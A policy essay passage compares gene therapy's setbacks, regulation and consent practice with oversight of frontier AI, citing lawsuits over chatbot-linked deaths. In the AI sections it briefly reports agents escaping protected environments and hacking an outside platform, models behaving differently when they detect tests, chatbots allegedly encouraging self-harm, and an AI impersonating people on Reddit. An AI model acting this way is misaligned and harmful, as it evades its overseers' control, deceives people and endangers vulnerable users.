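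The second setback was in some ways worse than the first, because it came from the field's first clear success. Babies with X-linked severe combined immunodeficiency (SCID-X1) inherit a fault in a protein that immune cells need to receive growth signals. They have no T cells, which direct much of the immune response, and their antibody-producing cells do not work. Without treatment, ordinary infections kill them.

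Doctors in Paris and London took blood stem cells from 20 of these children, ten in each city, used a retrovirus to add a working copy of the gene, and returned the cells. The French team announced the first cures in 2000. In 2002 two of its ten patients developed an illness like leukaemia, and other cases followed. *Immune Reconstitution After Gene Therapy Approaches in Patients With X-Linked Severe Combined Immunodeficiency Disease*, which gives the fullest count, reports that six of the 20 developed T-cell leukaemia between 2 and 14 years after treatment, five in Paris and one in London, and that one of them died of it. Many accounts still give five cases because the sixth appeared so late.

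Retroviruses insert their genes at random, and in most of the children who fell ill the new gene had landed near *LMO2*, a gene that promotes the growth of blood cells. The vector still carried the virus's own enhancers, stretches of DNA that switch on nearby genes, and they switched on *LMO2*. The affected cells multiplied, picked up further mutations and became cancerous. Orkin and Motulsky's panel had warned of this danger in 1995, but nobody could say how often it would happen.

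Even afterwards, the risk of leukaemia was hard to predict. Children with ADA deficiency, the disease DeSilva had, received stem cells treated with similar vectors. The gene landed near *LMO2* in some of their cells too, but none of these children had developed leukaemia when researchers compared the two groups. In a later trial of the same type of vector for Wiskott-Aldrich syndrome, another inherited immune disease, seven of the ten patients developed leukaemia within about five years, according to *Insulators to Improve the Safety of Retroviral Vectors for HIV Gene Therapy*. The risk depended on the disease as well as the vector, so a good safety record in one group of patients was weak evidence that the treatment would be safe in another.

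*DNA as Therapeutics* records that in January 2003 the FDA halted American trials that used retroviruses in blood stem cells, and that it eased the ban that April. Some still thought the treatment could be justified despite the leukaemias. Eighteen of the 20 children with SCID-X1 survived, most with a working immune system, and in those who recovered from leukaemia the T cells largely grew back after chemotherapy. The American and European gene therapy societies argued that doctors should compare the treatment's risk with the risk of the usual alternative. For a child without a matched donor, that was a transplant from a half-matched relative, which is also dangerous. The argument was a good one for this disease, but it would not have justified the risk to Gelsinger, whose condition was under control.

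### Better vectors

Researchers then replaced the vectors that had done the harm, at least for inherited disease. For blood cells they used lentiviruses, relatives of HIV that also splice a gene into the chromosomes, but usually in less dangerous places. For cells inside the body they used AAV. Ay and Reinisch (2024), in *Gene therapy: principles, challenges and use in clinical practice*, explain that AAV causes no known disease, provokes a weaker immune response than adenovirus, and rarely inserts its gene into a chromosome. The gene stays separate in the cell's nucleus and can keep working for as long as the cell lives. It may be lost if the cell divides, so AAV suits cells that seldom divide, such as those of the eye, nerves and liver.

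Work on AAV began before the scandals, not in response to them. Jude Samulski, a virologist at the University of North Carolina, had come across the virus in a textbook years earlier. By 1994 he and a student had shown in animals that a gene delivered by AAV kept working for life. Other scientists did not believe them, and they could not publish until 1996. Samulski recalled in Science News' *How gene therapy overcame high-profile failures* that in the mid-2000s he avoided the words "gene therapy" and told people he worked on "biological nanoparticles". By 2010 several groups had found new and better versions of AAV. James Wilson, the sponsor of the trial in which Gelsinger died, was among the scientists who found them.

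The trial database shows that AAV and lentiviruses became more common. AAV accounted for 19 of the 918 trials up to January 2004 and 155 of the 2,335 up to 2015. Lentiviruses were too rare in 2004 to have their own line in the table, but by 2015 they accounted for 134 trials. Investigators continued to start adenovirus trials at much the same yearly rate as before, adding about 280 in those 12 years.

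The new vectors have their own dangers. At high doses, AAV can set off immune reactions that destroy the liver, inflame the heart or clot the small blood vessels. Patients have died in recent years, among them boys treated with Elevidys, a therapy for muscular dystrophy, and a child in a trial by the company Capsida in 2025. Doctors can dampen the immune response with steroids, but dose is still a problem, as it was in 1999, because a treatment that must reach muscle throughout the body needs a lot of virus.

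### The approved therapies

The first approval in the European Union came 13 years after Gelsinger's death. The main ones since are in the table.

| Year and place | Therapy | Disease | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, EU | Glybera | A rare disorder of fat metabolism | AAV injected into muscle |
| 2016, EU | Strimvelis | ADA deficiency | Retrovirus, in the patient's own stem cells |
| 2017, US | Kymriah and Yescarta | Certain blood cancers | CAR-T: immune cells given a gene that makes them attack the cancer |
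| 2017, US | Luxturna | An inherited form of blindness | AAV injected into the eye |
| 2019, US | Zolgensma | Spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease of infants | AAV given through a vein |
| 2023, US | Casgevy | Sickle cell disease | CRISPR, which cuts DNA at a chosen place, used on the patient's stem cells |

In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a gene-editing drug they had designed for his particular mutation. His disease belongs to the same family as Gelsinger's and also lets ammonia build up in the blood. Scientists had already used gene therapy to treat Gelsinger's own disease, OTC deficiency, successfully in 2021, according to Live Science.

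There are few gene therapy products compared with the thousands of trials, and the number depends on what is counted. *Development and Clinical Translation of Approved Gene Therapy Products for Genetic Disorders* lists twenty worldwide by 2019, while Science News later cited a trade group's list of nine. According to Ay and Reinisch, European regulators had approved about fifteen of the products on the market by May 2024, including six CAR-T therapies.

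Approval has not guaranteed that patients can get a treatment, either. Glybera's maker wanted about €1.1 million per patient. France's health authority declined to recommend the therapy, and the company let its licence lapse in 2017. Bluebird Bio withdrew two approved therapies from Europe because it could not agree on payment, according to *Clinical hematopoietic stem cell-based gene therapy*. The owner of Strimvelis dropped it, and an Italian charity took it over. In 2022, during a sharp fall in biotechnology shares, Bluebird warned that it might run out of cash. BioPharma Dive counted at least nine other cell and gene therapy firms that were laying off staff, cutting costs or reorganising their research. This second slump followed years of approvals, which is another reason not to blame every funding shortage on a loss of public trust.

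In 2026 the FDA loosened some of its requirements for cell and gene therapies. It also opened a new route for personalised treatments like the one the Philadelphia baby received, because nobody can run an ordinary trial of a drug made for a single patient.

### Five explanations of the recovery

Better science is the explanation for the recovery with the most evidence. Growth was fastest in trials that used the new vectors, while adenovirus trials held steady. The timing also fits. Researchers restored some sight to people with inherited blindness, and in 2009 a team in Milan reported treating ADA deficiency without causing leukaemia. Large-scale investment came a few years later. Most of the experts BioCentury consulted in 2015 agreed that better vectors had laid the groundwork, although some thought excitement about CAR-T and gene editing had triggered the surge in investment.

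A second view is that stricter oversight restored trust, which revived the field. American regulators tightened their supervision in 2000 and European ones in 2001. The number of new trials reached a record in 2008 under those rules, so stricter oversight did not prevent a recovery, but evidence that it caused one is hard to find. Kapoor and Klueter analysed more than 7,000 newspaper and journal articles on gene therapy and antibodies, and found that coverage of gene therapy turned sharply negative between 1999 and 2002 and then slowly improved. But journalists may have been responding to better results rather than to stricter oversight. Recruitment records would be more useful evidence. If oversight restored trust, volunteers should have become easier to recruit before the successes of the late 2000s, especially in the countries that had tightened their rules the most.

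Patient demand probably explains how the field survived, though not when it recovered. Parents of sick children set up foundations that paid scientists. Samulski said these foundations "kept labs alive" that would otherwise have closed or moved to more profitable work. But parents were as desperate in 2003 as in 2013, so their demand alone cannot explain the change between those years. One could test its influence by checking whether research declined less for diseases with rich foundations than for equally severe diseases without them.

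Renewed investment clearly sped up the recovery, but it is unclear whether it did more than follow good results. Hanna and colleagues suggest that Glybera's approval in 2012 encouraged investors. Since Glybera was a commercial failure, it may have done so by showing that a regulator would approve a gene therapy. Gene therapy's share of all biotechnology investment would help answer this. If the share stayed level while the total grew, the field was mostly benefiting from a general boom, but if it rose soon after each successful trial, investors were responding to the science.

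Lighter rules are the least likely cause of the recovery, because they came late. The FDA's 2026 changes cannot explain a revival that was well under way by 2015. They look more like a result of the revival, with the FDA relaxing its rules after some years of useful treatments. Europe is a partial exception. It approved Glybera under "exceptional circumstances", a procedure that accepts incomplete data when a disease is very rare, and later added other fast routes to market. These routes may well have brought some products to patients sooner. Testing this would require comparing how long therapies took to win approval by the fast and ordinary routes, and how well each group worked afterwards.

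On this evidence, gene therapy recovered mainly because vectors improved, and families and public funders kept researchers employed until better vectors were available. Oversight may have mattered a good deal by preventing another scandal while the science was weak, but the figures can't show whether it did.

### Whether caution cost lives

*Small populations, big impact* contends that reactions to publicity about harm can be disproportionate, and that the resulting hesitation delays progress for people with rare diseases, who often have no other treatment. The best example is the trial in Milan. After the leukaemia cases, Maria Grazia Roncarolo's team could enrol only one patient at a time, and it needed eight years to treat the first 14. The treatment worked, but some children who could have had it in those years presumably did not.

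How many patients died for lack of gene therapy is a separate question. Some had alternatives, such as a transplant or injections of the missing enzyme. For most other diseases, delay could have caused few deaths directly, because no effective gene therapy existed yet. For instance, giving Targeted Genetics' product to more cystic fibrosis patients would not have helped them breathe.

The larger harm was probably indirect. If companies had not cut their research and grants had not been so scarce, scientists might have developed the better vectors some years sooner, and some children who died of spinal muscular atrophy before 2019 might have lived. That loss is serious, though nobody can put a number on it. Regulators' holds account for only part of it, because failed products and falling share prices also drove money away.

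The regulators also could not have known in 2003 which trials were safe to speed up. Roncarolo's patients did well with a retroviral vector, but most of the ten people in the Wiskott-Aldrich trial, who received the same type of vector, developed leukaemia.

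## How to judge whether a medical safeguard would work for frontier AI

Gene therapy's safeguards depended on conditions that its overseers could mostly take for granted, such as investigators knowing who their volunteers were and measuring every dose of the vector. A rule that worked in medicine may achieve nothing where frontier AI lacks such conditions.

### Six conditions

The test below is a working tool drawn from gene therapy's history, not an established legal or scientific standard. It asks whether six conditions hold:

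1. Overseers know who is at risk, and that person can refuse.
2. Somebody can measure and limit the exposure.
3. Investigators can trace harm to the product.
4. Some body can lawfully stop the product's use.
5. Stopping use ends further exposure.
6. Developers cannot easily escape the rules by moving, and a race with competitors does not push them to cut corners.

The doctors in the Gelsinger trial knew all 18 volunteers by name, and each volunteer could have said no, but AI can contribute to the injury of people who have never used it. After a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, families of the victims filed seven suits against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Michigan Public (2026) reported their allegation that the company had flagged the shooter's account for planning gun violence and had not told the authorities. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put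 image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputes later claims about how its executives made that decision. Whatever the courts decide, a consent form could not have protected the victims, because nobody would have asked for their consent.

Gene therapists could count the virus particles in a dose and raise it step by step. AI has no comparable unit of exposure. A company can count messages, as the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, have done. Their *First Amended Complaint*, filed by the law firm Edelson PC, alleges that he went from a few dozen chats a day with ChatGPT in January to more than 300 a day by April. But 300 messages about geometry are a different exposure from 300 about despair, so a cap on messages would be a crude way to limit harm.

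Harm was comparatively easy to trace in gene therapy. In most of the children who developed leukaemia, scientists could identify the gene next to which the vector had inserted itself. A chatbot's logs are also good evidence because they record every word it produced, but we can't tell from them what the user would have done without it.

The fourth condition was met because the FDA could put a trial on clinical hold, as it did at Penn in January 2000. The United States has no regulator with equivalent power over AI models. When four campaign groups sought an injunction against five frontier developers in November 2026, they had to rely on California's general law against unfair competition, as Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) shows.

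Gene therapy only partly met the fifth condition. The FDA could stop new patients from receiving retroviruses, but people who had already received one still carried it in their cells, and leukaemia could appear years later. An AI developer that runs a model on its own computers meets the condition more fully, because it can switch the model off for everyone at once. If the model is open-weight, the developer can do nothing about the copies other people hold.

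Martin Cline escaped oversight by taking his experiment abroad, and he was punished only afterward. An AI company can serve foreign customers without moving. It may also feel too rushed to be careful. Raine's parents allege that OpenAI cut short the safety testing of GPT-4o, the model their son used, because it was competing with Google and others.

Few safeguards need all six conditions. Informed consent depends mainly on the first. Dose escalation requires a measurable exposure, harm that shows up and can be traced, and a way to stop before the next group is dosed. A clinical hold depends on the last three. To judge a proposal, one can work out which conditions it needs, check whether AI meets them, and ask whether a law could create any that are missing.

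That last step matters because regulators helped create medicine's favourable conditions. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines what the FDA needs to approve drugs, including a product it can identify, firms it can find, and tests it can observe. The paper points out that the FDA can see drug trials partly because the law makes companies register every drug under study. A legislature could make AI developers register their models too, but it could not retrieve an open-weight model from the people who have downloaded it.

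### A boom with customers

Gene therapy had overseers before the first patient was treated with official approval, though enthusiasts were promoting it long before it had a product. Rules for AI are arriving after companies already have customers. OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, and California's SB 53 took effect just over three years later.

This makes AI harder to stop. A hold on a gene therapy trial took away a chance of benefit that was small for most volunteers. Switching off a popular model would interrupt the work of people who rely on it, and they would complain to their representatives. But regulators can also learn a great deal about how the product behaves outside a laboratory, if companies let them see the evidence.

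Widespread use of AI can also be mistaken for proof of benefit. Orkin and Motulsky could ask whether gene therapy patients had got better. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, argues that policymakers seldom ask the equivalent question about AI and that there is no agreement on how to answer it. Usage is a poor measure of benefit. If his parents' figures are right, Raine was using ChatGPT most heavily in the weeks before he died.

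The leading AI developers also earn billions of dollars a year from customers, whereas gene therapy companies had nothing to sell and so had little money coming in when investors lost interest. By the Raine family's account, OpenAI's valuation rose from $86 billion to $300 billion in less than a year after it launched GPT-4o. AI companies are therefore less likely to run short of money after a scandal than gene therapy companies were in 2000. But they also rely heavily on investors, and gene therapy's history suggests that a fall in share prices can damage an industry more than a death does.

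The fear that one accident will set AI back by a decade therefore looks exaggerated. But advocates of regulation often tell companies that safety rules will protect them from ruinous scandals, and a company that expects to survive its scandals has less reason to listen.

### Why one death changed gene therapy

Raine's parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). *Raine v. OpenAI* was the first known wrongful death suit against the company, though a Florida mother had sued another chatbot maker, Character.AI, the year before. The parents allege that ChatGPT drew their son away from his family and encouraged his plans. They also allege that OpenAI deliberately loosened a safeguard in May 2024, five days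 before launching GPT-4o, by replacing ChatGPT's instruction to refuse to discuss self-harm with one to stay in the conversation.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the teenager's death. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company told the court that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. After the suit, OpenAI announced parental controls and alerts for parents whose child may be in distress.

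Many more cases followed. In February 2026 the San Francisco court grouped twelve of them together, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Eight state attorneys general sued in October, after Florida sued in June. They mainly accuse OpenAI of advertising a product as safe when it had reason to know the product was harmful, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). As of 1 December, when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, no court had decided whether the company was liable.

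The deaths have had consequences, but much smaller ones than Gelsinger's death had. The obvious explanation is that causation is harder to prove. Gelsinger fell ill within a day of the infusion, and the autopsy pointed to the vector. Suicide usually has several causes, and among a billion users some people would take their own lives even if chatbots had no effect. Other cases may be easier to prove. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports a suit by the parents of a woman with epilepsy, who allege that the chatbot designed a schedule for reducing the drug that controlled her seizures. Doctors can testify about what happens when a patient stops taking such a drug.

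The FDA did not wait for proof of causation, however, so causation explains less than it seems to. The agency could act on poor oversight alone because it already had authority over the trial, a copy of the protocol and inspectors to send. The families suing OpenAI must first prove their case in court, and Raine's parents were still waiting fifteen months after they filed theirs. New state and EU duties to report serious incidents may give officials earlier notice, but this will be of limited use if those officials lack the power to act on it.

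The NIH's power to withdraw grants gave the government a second way to control gene therapy. Frontier AI developers rely on private investment and sales, so no American agency can discipline them this way.

The number of firms also matters, but it is hard to say whether having few makes a safeguard work better or worse. When the FDA stopped one university institute, over a hundred companies and many other laboratories carried on. Three American companies make the strongest public AI models, and an order against any one of them would affect a large share of users, so officials may hesitate to issue it. But three companies are easier to watch than a hundred. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that an FDA-style system may even require an industry with few firms.

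The lack of a regulator with power to act is probably the most important of these differences. It is also the only one a legislature could readily change.

### Proposals for approval before sale

Several groups have proposed filling the gap with a regulator like the FDA. In 2023, Altman asked a Senate subcommittee for an agency that would license the most capable models. The fullest early proposal is *Safe before sale* (2023), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group. It draws on interviews with 20 experts and compares general-purpose models with the riskiest class of medical device. It recommends that developers notify a regulator of large training runs, submit to outside audits, and prove their models safe before selling them. Uses in critical areas such as medicine could need a second approval.

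AI Now studied the FDA a year later and reached a different view of where approval should be required. It agreed that a regulator has the most power before a product goes on sale, when the company most wants its approval. But it thought the FDA's methods suited particular applications better than the underlying models, because nobody can list in advance all the harms a general-purpose model might do. For those models, it suggested borrowing from financial regulation, which deals with risks to a whole system.

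The Raine case shows why the disagreement is hard to settle. According to his parents, he first used ChatGPT for homework and later confided in it. A regulator that tested it only as a study aid would have missed that later use, but could never have finished testing every possible use. Regulators approving general-purpose chatbots would have to focus on a limited list of serious dangers, including self-harm, and accept that the list will be incomplete.

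Carpenter and Ezell also point out that a drug regulator mostly knows what can go wrong, such as liver damage, and has statistics for judging how likely it is. With frontier AI, experts cannot put reliable probabilities on some of the worst outcomes, or even describe them all. They also stress that approval works as a system. The regulator's power to refuse makes companies run the tests properly, and companies behave well because they will soon be back with another product. This last point seems to favour using approval for AI, since developers release new models several times a year and would constantly need the regulator's goodwill.

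Gene therapy also suggests that approval before sale comes too late. Gelsinger died in a Phase I trial, years before anyone could have sold the treatment. The FDA had authority over that trial because its control over drugs begins before the first human test. The closest equivalent in AI is internal deployment. According to Platkin LLP, hundreds of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from protected environments inside OpenAI in July 2026 and hacked an outside platform, and the company found out only days later. A requirement for approval before sale would not have covered those agents.

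Governments have adopted very little of this. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order made developers report certain test results but did not make them wait for permission, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California, New York and Illinois have since chosen to make developers publish safety frameworks and report incidents. The EU's AI Act will require systems for some high-risk uses to be checked against set standards before sale, which is narrower than the FDA's judgment of whether a drug is worth its risks. In November 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a power closer to the FDA's, which would let the government block risky training.

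### Genetics as a model, and the case for resilience

Alondra Nelson, a sociologist who has worked on AI policy in the White House, takes a different lesson from genetics. Her *Science* article *An ELSI for AI* (2025) opens with a list of recent harms that includes Raine's death and a man whom police jailed after a facial recognition error. She concedes that nobody has comprehensive data on how often AI fails. She wants an AI version of the programme on ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) that accompanied the Human Genome Project, the effort to read all human DNA, with the affected communities at its centre. Making Science Public's *Participation at the core* (2025) explains that the project set aside substantial funding in the 1990s to study its own effects on society.

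The proposal needs almost none of the six conditions. Researchers can study harm to bystanders as well as users, in any country. But ELSI researchers could not stop anything. The closest equivalent in gene therapy was the RAC's public discussion of protocols. In 1995 its members raised the right worries about the Penn trial and won a change, which the FDA later reversed. An ELSI programme for AI could not replace regulators, but it would help them ask better questions.

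Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton (this Kapoor is not the co-author of the patent study), doubt that governments should try to control access to AI models at all. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue for resilience, meaning that society should strengthen its defences so it can absorb harm from any source. For example, they would rather fix vulnerable software than restrict the AI models that hackers could use to find its flaws. They think licensing would concentrate the technology in a few companies, leaving everyone dependent on those companies making no mistakes.

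Narayanan and Kapoor's argument for resilience is strongest where the last three conditions fail, as they do for open-weight models, because defence is the only option left when nobody can recall a model. The argument is weaker for a model that one company runs on its own computers, where changing the product may be quicker and cheaper than preparing everyone who might be harmed. It also assumes there is time to prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to transform the economy over decades, and resilience looks less likely to be enough if the most dangerous abilities arrive sooner.

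### The race

Opponents of licensing often argue that national rules are self-defeating. AI Now quotes Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, who say an "FDA for algorithms" would cause stagnation and make America lose its lead. A more worrying version of the argument is that a country that slows its own developers will still face the same dangers from models a rival built less carefully.

Supporters of national rules reply that a country can apply them to any company that sells there. A foreign drug maker must satisfy the FDA to sell in the United States, and a foreign AI company could face the same requirement. Supporters also argue that the leading developers are American, so American rules would bind the companies that matter most, and that reporting an accident hardly slows a developer down.

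Gene therapy partly tests the racing argument, that strict rules at home let countries with easier rules take the lead. In 2003 China approved Gendicine, an adenovirus treatment for head and neck cancer, nine years before the EU approved its first gene therapy. American and European developers still produced most of the treatments that revived the field, so being first to market under easier rules did not decide who led it. The comparison is limited because Gendicine posed no danger to anyone who did not receive it, whereas people anywhere can download an open-weight model and use it against people in other countries. The racing argument is therefore a serious objection to a long national pause, but a weak one to duties that take a developer a few days.

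### The trouble with a single case

Anyone who picks one historical case can usually find in it the conclusion they wanted. In gene therapy, they can cite Gelsinger's death to argue for strict enforcement, the children who waited for treatment in Milan to argue for speed, and the new vectors to argue for leaving scientists alone to solve the problem. Nuclear power or the early internet would offer different lessons to choose from. Carpenter and Ezell complain that the debate over an FDA for AI has largely relied on vague metaphors.

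The objection is good, and breaking the comparison into conditions only partly answers it. Doing so makes the claims specific enough to be proved wrong, and it suggests that gene therapy's failures are better evidence than its successes. Penn's investigators broke a clear stopping rule even though they had few patients, measured doses and a regulator they could phone. An AI company, where conditions are harder, is unlikely to follow a similar rule unless someone enforces it. The FDA's hold worked on a university, but this is much weaker evidence that a hold would work on a company with a billion users.

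The six conditions come from gene therapy, so they leave out problems that gene therapists never had. Some AI models, unlike gene therapy vectors, behave differently when they detect signs of a test, and none of the conditions covers that.

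## Telling people the risks and asking their consent

Consent to research is valid only if investigators disclose what matters and the volunteer understands it, agrees without pressure and can withdraw later. The right to withdraw protects volunteers less in gene therapy than in most research. They can refuse further tests, but nobody can remove the vector once it has been given, so what they know beforehand matters more.

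The Penn trial did fairly well on free choice, much better than it did on disclosure and understanding. The investigators paid volunteers nothing. Jesse Gelsinger first heard of the trial at 17, had to wait until he was an adult, and then had almost three months between the consent meeting and the infusion.

### The Penn consent form

The investigators named three main risks in the consent form, according to Steinbrook. The adenovirus might inflame the liver, might provoke an immune response that damaged the liver, and would probably prevent the volunteer from benefiting from the same vector later. They warned that a volunteer whose liver failed might need a transplant. They wrote that they did not expect any long-term improvement in the disease.

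They gave a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious complications, including death, from the liver biopsy that was to follow the infusion. Gelsinger's father, Paul, came to think of the biopsy as the most dangerous part. He arranged to fly to Philadelphia for it and let his son travel alone for the infusion. He seems to have worried more about the biopsy's small risk, which had a number attached, than about the infusion's larger risk, which had none.

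The form did not mention that monkeys had died or that earlier volunteers had had serious side effects. Alan Milstein, the family's lawyer, argued in Bioethics Today's *On gene therapy and informed consent* that the family could have understood the facts the team left out. He is surely right, since it takes no training in genetics to understand that animals died. He was replying to some commentators who had suggested that the real difficulty was the science, which an 18-year-old and his father could not be expected to follow.

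It is harder to say whether those facts would have changed the decision. Paul Gelsinger first heard about the monkeys in early November 1999, about six weeks after the death. An investigator told him the team had since made the vector much safer, which satisfied him at the time. The same reassurance might have worked in June, but it would have been incomplete, because one of the monkeys with a clotting disorder had received the new vector.

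Milstein also objected to the form's tone. He told Katsnelson, in *Fixing gene therapy trials*, that the form made a risky procedure sound harmless by comparing gene therapy to a taxi cab delivering a healthy gene. This complaint is less convincing, because people need some picture of what a vector does. The NIH's later advice on consent recommends a similar comparison, with the vector as a car and the gene as its passenger.

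The consent form disclosed in a single sentence that the university, James Wilson and his company Genovo "have a financial interest in a successful outcome" of the research. Few consent forms of the time disclosed even this much, but the sentence didn't describe the interests or their size. Paul Gelsinger seems to have learned little from it, since his first question when he met Wilson that November was about Wilson's financial position.

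### "This really works"

Paul Gelsinger's *Jesse's Intent* describes two conversations with the investigators. In one, on 22 June 1999, the surgeon Steven Raper spent 45 minutes going through the consent form with the family. He told them that Jesse would not benefit, because even if the genes worked, his immune system would destroy the virus within four to six weeks. Raper expected flu-like symptoms and mentioned a remote chance of hepatitis, adding that the liver can regenerate.

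About five weeks later Mark Batshaw, the expert on the disease, telephoned. Paul Gelsinger recalls Batshaw saying that the treatment had worked for a while in mice and that the most recent volunteer had become 50% better at excreting ammonia. "Wow! This really works," Gelsinger answered. He writes that they never discussed the dangers and that he dropped his guard. He learned only in December, at the RAC's meeting on his son's death, that the treatment had never been shown to work in people. He later wrote in Bioethics Today's *A comment from Paul Gelsinger on gene therapy and informed consent* that the volunteer's improvement had nothing to do with the vector. This account of the call relies on Gelsinger's memory, and the family's lawsuit was settled before a court could test it.

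Paul Appelbaum, a psychiatrist, and his colleagues described the therapeutic misconception in 1982. *Reevaluating the Ethical Issues in Porcine‐to‐Human Heart Xenotransplantation* explains it as a patient's mistaken belief that a study, like ordinary medical care, is designed to benefit them. Paul Gelsinger made a slightly different mistake. He knew that the trial would not treat his son, but he believed that the treatment worked. *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research* uses the term "therapeutic misestimation" for overestimating the benefit of taking part or underestimating its risk.

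Telling a volunteer "you will not benefit," as Raper had done, corrects the misconception but not a belief that the treatment already works. Someone who believes that sees a safety trial as a formality.

The last check on the consent process also failed. According to *Jesse's Intent*, the nurse who had witnessed the consent meeting resigned about ten days before Jesse took part, because nobody would properly answer her questions about side effects. She told the family her reason only after Jesse died, when his father contacted her.

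### What gene therapy forms told volunteers

Penn's form was not unusually bad. *Consent Forms and the Therapeutic Misconception* (King, Henderson and colleagues, 2005) examined 321 forms from gene transfer trials between 1990 and August 2000, over 90% of those eligible. Although 69% of the trials were in Phase I, all but six of the forms suggested that the volunteer might benefit directly, and only 45 described a benefit as unlikely. Of the 174 forms for dose-escalation trials, 85 did not explain the design, so volunteers could not learn from them that their dose depended on when they joined.

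Many forms were inconsistent about benefits. In 56 of them, the benefits section said nothing more definite than "you may or may not benefit", while another section suggested a specific benefit, such as a longer life. Clearer wording was possible. King's *Informed Consent in Gene Transfer Research* compares the forms that two hospitals used for the same Phase I trial in brain cancer. One said that volunteers should not expect any benefit, while the other described how the "treatment" might strengthen their immune system against the cancer.

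Between 2000 and 2002, the same research group interviewed 39 lead investigators, 37 study coordinators and 68 volunteers from 41 trials. About half of the investigators expected their own volunteers to benefit. One, pressed for a yes or no, wanted to say yes but settled on no, calling it "the moral response". *Therapeutic misconception in early phase gene transfer trials* (Henderson, Easter and colleagues, 2006) found that volunteers' misconceptions were related to their education, their type of disease and what staff had said about the chance of benefit, which is the only one of the three that staff can change.

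After Gelsinger's death, the NIH wrote guidance on consent for gene transfer trials, which the RAC endorsed in December 2003. It advised investigators to stop calling an unproven procedure a treatment, to tell volunteers their dose and how earlier volunteers had fared, and to disclose their financial interests. It included a model sentence saying that an investigator with shares "may make more money" if the results are good. If the Penn team had followed this advice, Gelsinger would have known about the earlier liver reactions. But the guidance was voluntary, and King's forms all predate it, so we cannot tell from them whether it helped. Milstein thought that little had changed by 2007, when Jolee Mohr, aged 36, died after receiving an experimental gene therapy for arthritis. He was also representing her family, so he was not neutral, but Wilson wrote at about the same time that reform had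 apparently not gone far enough.

### What volunteers understand

Better forms would help only if people understood them. *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) pooled 103 studies of all kinds of clinical trial. About 76% of participants understood that they could withdraw at any time, 70% understood the trial's purpose and 67% understood its risks. Understanding had not improved over 30 years.

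These percentages depend heavily on how researchers test understanding. Tam and colleagues found that 53% of participants understood what a placebo was. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials*, put it at 4.8%. Understanding cannot have fallen that far in the nine years between the reviews, so they must have counted different studies or different kinds of answer. Pietrzykowski, in *The reality of informed consent*, included only studies that tested what patients understood, rather than asking whether they felt well informed, and found that only a small minority understood the risks. A regulator can conclude that a signature is poor evidence of understanding, but should not rely on any one figure for the share of participants who understand.

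A short explanation can help people understand how research differs from care. Christopher, Appelbaum and colleagues (2017), in *Reducing therapeutic misconception*, asked 154 patients to consider joining an imaginary trial. Half of them first watched a 12-minute slideshow on the difference. Those who watched it scored about five points lower on a 40-point scale of therapeutic misconception. But 52% of them were willing to join, compared with 56% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers welcomed this, since investigators had feared that frank explanations would drive volunteers away. It also suggests that informing people may do little to keep them out of danger. Investigators owe volunteers the truth whether or not it changes their minds, but a regulator who wants fewer injuries will need other safeguards.

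### People who use AI

AI users come closest to giving consent when they accept terms of service, which are contracts that companies write largely to set rules for users and limit their own liability. A father with some scientific training could spend 45 minutes with a surgeon and still misunderstand what he was told, so people who accept terms they have not read are unlikely to do better. Some have little choice, because their employer or school has chosen the product. Users can at least stop using a product, but a conversation already used for training is hard to remove from the model, just as a gene therapy vector is hard to remove from a patient's liver.

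The most useful lesson from gene therapy is to disclose known failures. Penn's consent form gave general warnings but left out what had happened to monkeys and earlier volunteers. A notice under a chatbot that it can make mistakes has the same fault. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. That is specific enough for a user or parent to act on, and OpenAI should show it on the screen when a conversation grows long, not only on its website.

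Companies may warn people about a fault instead of fixing it. Something like this happened in medicine, where reforms to address researchers' financial conflicts mostly consisted of more disclosure, according to *Why too much biomedical research is often undeserving of the public’s trust* (Yarborough, 2025). A disclosure rule should therefore not change the developer's duty to fix the fault or its liability for harm.

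The protection of minors in clinical trials carries over to AI in principle but is harder to apply. A child can usually join a trial only if a parent gives permission and the child, when old enough, agrees. Investigators know their volunteers' ages, but an AI company has to estimate a user's age or ask for proof, which means collecting identity documents from adults too. Parental controls, which OpenAI introduced after Adam Raine's parents sued, help only if parents know about the account. A more dependable rule would apply the stricter settings to everyone the company cannot confidently identify as an adult. Some adults would find this annoying, but wrongly treating a 16-year-old as an adult may do far more damage.

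### People in AI experiments

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI to argue with people on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum whose members post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. They posted more than a thousand AI-written comments from accounts that appeared to belong to people. In some, the AI posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement. For some comments, the researchers had another model guess the reader's age, sex, ethnicity and politics from earlier posts so the AI could tailor its argument. They told the AI in its instructions that the users had given informed consent, although none had. The forum also banned undisclosed AI comments.

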